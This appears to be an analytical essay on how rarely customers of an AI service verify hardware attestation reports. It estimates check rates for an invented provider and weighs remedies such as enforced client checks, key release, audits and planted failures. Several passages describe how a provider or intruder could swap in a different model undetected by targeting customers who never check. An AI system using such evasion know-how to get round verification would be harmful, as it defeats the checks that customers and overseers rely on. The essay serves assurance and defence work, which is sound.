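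*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and the information and methods each requires. These include server logs, staff interviews and, at the top level, hardware attestation, but no evidence of whether customers verify anything. The UK government's work is mostly about the supply of assurance. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) names quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the market's main challenges. techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists the four actions that followed: a consortium to professionalize the market, a skills framework, work on information access, and an innovation fund. These actions may produce better auditors, but none would show whether customers act on the assurance they get.

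Nuclear regulators are much stricter about human actions. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lets a plant count an operator's action as a safety measure only if the operator has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault, and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures and assurance that staff follow them. The plant must show with evidence that people can perform the action reliably enough. It must also justify its assumptions about operators' behavior and analyze how much the results depend on those assumptions.

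Many customer checks would fail this test. A prompt leaves the customer's computer within milliseconds, so nobody has time to check anything unless software holds the prompt back. An AI provider can publish instructions and reference values, but it can't train its customers' staff or make sure they follow the instructions.

ONR also prefers engineered protection to procedures that people must follow, and expects a safety case to explain why better options aren't reasonably practicable. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* favors systems that keep a plant within safe limits without any action by the operator. By this standard, a provider that leaves a check to its customers should explain why it can't build the check into the client. A service that drafts marketing copy doesn't need a nuclear-style analysis, and ONR asks for evidence in proportion to the risk reduction claimed in the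 safety case.

### A check rate of 1.5%

Suppose the invented provider studies its 500 customers and finds that:

- 20% obtain the hardware report (100 customers);
- half of those run the verifier (50);
- 30% of those hold the right reference value (15);
- half of those would stop if the comparison failed (7 or 8).

The check rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5%.

Suppose the service starts running a different model for everyone. If customers act independently and all who stop report the failure, the detection formula gives a 99.95% chance (1 − 0.985⁵⁰⁰) of at least one report. If only one in ten of those who stop reports it, the chance falls to 53%.

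The 99.95% also doesn't account for how long an alarm takes. If each customer who checks does so on one random day a month, the chance of an alarm on the first day is only about 22%. And however quickly the alarm comes, customers' own checks would protect only 7 or 8 of them. Many of the other 492 may already have sent data to the wrong model.

A fault aimed at one randomly chosen customer has a 1.5% chance of detection. Repeating the attack on the same customer doesn't raise that chance much if checking is a habit, because a customer who never checks will miss every attempt. If the attacker can see who requests reports, they can choose one of the 400 customers who don't, and the chance of detection falls to zero.

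If customers report failures, these figures could support the claim that a change affecting all customers for several months would very probably be discovered. But they can't establish that the service runs only the evaluated model, because a change affecting one customer would almost certainly go unnoticed.

Changing the assumptions shows which improvements would matter most:

| What changes | Check rate |
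|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% |
| All customers obtain the report | 7.5% |
| All who obtain it run the verifier | 3% |
| All who run the verifier hold the right reference value | 5% |
| All who see a failure stop | 3% |
| All obtain the report, run the verifier and hold the right value, but half ignore failures | 50% |
| 90% of customers use a client library that enforces the check | 90% |

The last row applies only if the library fetches each report, has the right reference values and connects only when the report matches them. The library would then block a fault served to everyone for 450 customers before they sent anything. It would have about a 90% chance of stopping a fault aimed at a random customer, but an attacker who knew which 50 customers didn't use the library could target one of them with little risk. A mistake in the library's list of reference values could also expose all 450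 at once.

### What the remedies cost and whom they require customers to trust

| Remedy | What it improves | Main cost | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced check in the client | Running, comparing and stopping | Maintaining the client, and outages after false alarms | Whoever ships the client |
| Keys or data released only after a pass | Running, comparing and stopping | Maintaining a key service and its rules | Whoever runs the key service |
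| Check by an auditor, registry or regulator | Running and comparing | $300,000 or more for an audit of an AI company | The auditor, registry or regulator |
| Planted failures | Knowledge of the check rate | Some interrupted sessions | Whoever plants and counts them |
| Published check rates | Knowledge of the check rate | Collecting the figures | The provider, unless somebody audits the figures |
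| Contract terms | Incentives | Legal work and disputes | The courts, and the other party's ability to pay |

An enforced check moves the customer's trust to whoever ships the client, which matters most when the provider ships it. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the provider's servers and the same chance of taking over the client. The chance of both is 1 in 10,000 if the two are independent, but it could be close to 1 in 100 if one team releases both with the same passwords. Barrett and colleagues left a similar doubt open in their robotics example, where the argument required that several safeguards have no failure in common.

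Another company can maintain the client, or customers can write their own. If writing one cost about $4,000, as in the earlier example of automating Phala's checks, all 500 customers together would spend about $2 million. A shared open-source client maintained by someone other than the provider would be far cheaper and probably the best choice for most customers. The safety case would then need to explain how customers know they have the genuine client, since pip and npm don't check this by default.

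**Releasing keys after a pass.** This works well for data that the customer stores in encrypted form. Suppose a hospital wants an AI service to search its patient records:

1. The hospital keeps the decryption key in a key service that the AI provider doesn't control.
2. The AI server asks for the key and sends its hardware report.
3. The key service verifies the report and compares it with the hospital's rules.
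4. If the report passes, the key service encrypts the key so that only that TEE can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

If nobody runs this check, the server can't read the records. *Operationalizing Confidential Computing*, by CENSUS, a security company that sells such systems, also recommends logging what the service verified and enforced. The hospital could calculate its own check rate from these logs.

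Model developers can protect their weights in the same way. Gloria Z recommends releasing the key to the weights only after the developer verifies the server's report. The developer has a strong reason to run this check because it protects the developer's own property. But the check doesn't show that customers get that model, since a provider could still answer some of them with a different model that needs no key.

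*Frontier AI Auditing* very loosely estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. From level 2 upward, auditors confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited, for example by comparing statistical patterns. A $1 million audit would cost $2,000 per customer of the invented provider, and would cover much more than which model is running.

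Customers then have to rely on the auditor. Level 2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they can miss undisclosed systems. Level 4 is meant to detect even small hidden systems through hardware attestation, several independent audit teams and unannounced inspections. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggested that this might be possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon. It also proposed waiting periods for auditors who move to the companies they audit, limits on the share of their income from any one client and, from level 3, payment by somebody other than the audited company. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but customers would still need to know when the auditor last checked and what it examined.

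An auditor who connects to the service and verifies its hardware report also learns nothing about the server that answers a particular hospital. Clients could solve this by forwarding every report they receive to an outside registry. The reports contain no prompts, and the registry's operator could compare them to detect whether one customer's server differed from the rest.

Regulators could help most with services that supply no evidence, where the check rate is zero whatever customers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers hardware-protected inference through its developer interface, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature. The paper attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that the companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. The law would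 also have to specify who verifies the resulting reports, or millions of them might go unchecked.

**Contract terms.** A contract can require customers to use a client that enforces the check, but the requirement doesn't show that every machine complies, as with OpenAI's computers in the TanStack attack. A term that makes the provider pay for undisclosed changes may be more useful, because it applies even when the customer checks nothing. The reviewer should treat that term as evidence about the provider's incentives and leave the estimated check rate unchanged.

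### Planted failures

A provider can measure the check rate directly by sending customers a report that should fail and counting how many stop. This also measures the stopping factor without waiting for a real fault.

Roughtime is a protocol for getting the time from servers that sign their answers. Google's *Roughtime Ecosystem* describes a plan for servers to deliberately answer a small fraction of requests with the wrong time, in a message that is also invalid in some other way. A client that performs all the checks rejects the answer, while one that skips a check gets a nonsensical time, so its developers are likely to notice the bug before an attacker does. IETF's *Roughtime* (2026), a draft standard, recommends the practice but forbids servers to send a wrong time with valid signatures, because that could fool a client that had performed every check.

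The hypothetical provider could send two kinds of hardware report that clients should reject. The first would have an invalid signature. The second would be genuine but come from a TEE running a harmless, unapproved program, so only a customer with the right reference value could reject it. If a client accepted either report and sent a prompt, a safe server would discard the prompt and reply that the client had failed to check the report.

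If the provider sent each customer one failure of each kind, about 25 of the 500 would stop at the invalid signature and 7 or 8 at the unapproved program. The difference would show that many customers run the verifier without the right reference value. The estimated check rate would be imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 3.1% if 8 of the 500 stopped. For an enforced check, catching all of about 300 planted failures would give 95% confidence that the check rate was at least 99%.

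Planted failures can make people less careful. If the provider plants a failure in one of every 1,000 sessions and real faults affect one session in 10 million, only about one failure in 10,000 is real. Customers who have to decide for themselves whether to continue would soon learn to click through. Software can reconnect after a failure, so frequent planted failures suit enforced checks much better.

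A provider could also dismiss a real fault as a test. To prevent this, it could publish a hash of the list of planned failures in advance and reveal the list afterward. Any failure not on the list would need another explanation. An outside auditor should choose the sessions and count the results, because the provider benefits from a high figure.

There seems to be no public report of an AI provider planting bad hardware reports to measure its customers' checks.

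### Whether the possibility of a check deters cheating

A provider might argue that the possibility of a check keeps it honest even if few customers run one, and this argument is much stronger for widespread cheating than for cheating aimed at one customer. If the provider cheats one customer, its chance of being caught is 1.5%. By the inspection-game formula, that deters a rational provider only if the penalty is at least about 66 times the gain from cheating. A large company with a reputation to protect may face a penalty that large, but an anonymous reseller probably doesn't. If the provider cheats all 500 customers, the chance of exposure rises to 99.95% under the earlier assumptions, and almost any penalty is enough to deter it.

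The best field evidence comes from a randomized experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, reported in Olken (2007), *Monitoring Corruption*. Missing spending was measured as the gap between each project's official costs and independent engineers' estimates. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. The teams with the 100% chance knew they would be audited, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. A certain audit therefore prevented a good deal of misspending that a 4% chance of an audit did not.

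Olken also tested encouraging villagers to monitor the projects, which had little effect on average. J-PAL suggests that local elites could control the process. Comment forms that looked anonymous had an effect only when schools distributed them, bypassing local officials. An AI provider that controls who can request a hardware report, and can see who does, has a similar advantage over its customers.

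Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and reached a more favorable conclusion about the villagers. Encouraging participation considerably reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when they expect an effective official audit. If AI customers behave the same way, they may do less checking of their own when a provider hires an auditor, so a safety case shouldn't simply add the benefits of the audit and the customers' checks together.

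A laboratory experiment gives less support to the deterrence argument. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 participants trade in markets where, as with car repairs, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In some versions, buyers could see which quality they had received, and in theory this should have led sellers to provide the right one. Sellers gave an inadequate product to 53% of the buyers who needed the better one in the basic market, and to 60% when buyers could see the quality, but the difference was not significant.

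A rule that sellers must provide adequate quality worked much better, raising the share of buyers willing to trade from 45% to 82%. Dulleck and colleagues call this rule "liability", but it made inadequate quality impossible instead of punishing it later, so it resembles an enforced check more than a lawsuit. Buyers in the other version could see what they had received but could punish the seller only by refusing to trade again. An AI customer who can prove a substitution and then get a refund or publish the evidence is in a stronger position.

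None of these studies involved AI services, and no study seems to have examined whether an AI provider behaved better because customers could check on it, even though they rarely did. A reviewer could still give the check some weight as a deterrent if the provider can't tell which customers run it, a failed check produces evidence that others can verify, and the provider would lose much more by being caught than it would gain by cheating. The reviewer should give deterrence no weight against accidental faults, or against an attacker who has broken in and has no reputation to lose.

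### What a provider would need to publish

Before a reviewer can credit customers' checks, the provider would need to publish at least:

- the number of active customers and sessions, and what it counts as one occasion for a check;
- how many customers obtained a valid report, and how often the service failed to supply one;
- how many planted failures of each kind it sent, and how many customers stopped;
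- how often customers' software rejected an honest server by mistake;
- how many customers who stopped told the provider or anyone else, and how long it took to warn the others;
- which verifiers customers use, who supplies the reference values, and how many customers depend on each;
- whether the provider or an intruder could tell which customers check.

The provider should give these figures per customer as well as per session. If one of 500 customers accounts for 90% of sessions and uses a client that enforces the check, those sessions are protected, but the other 499 customers may not be checking at all.

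The figures also need an expiry date. In Barrett and colleagues' robotics example, the safety case covers three months, and a new version of the model must be validated before it can contribute code. A new model or server program also changes the reference values, so the ones customers hold may be out of date. The provider should therefore repeat the planted failures after each major release. Until it does, the reviewer should assume a check rate of zero for any customer whose client doesn't update its reference values automatically.
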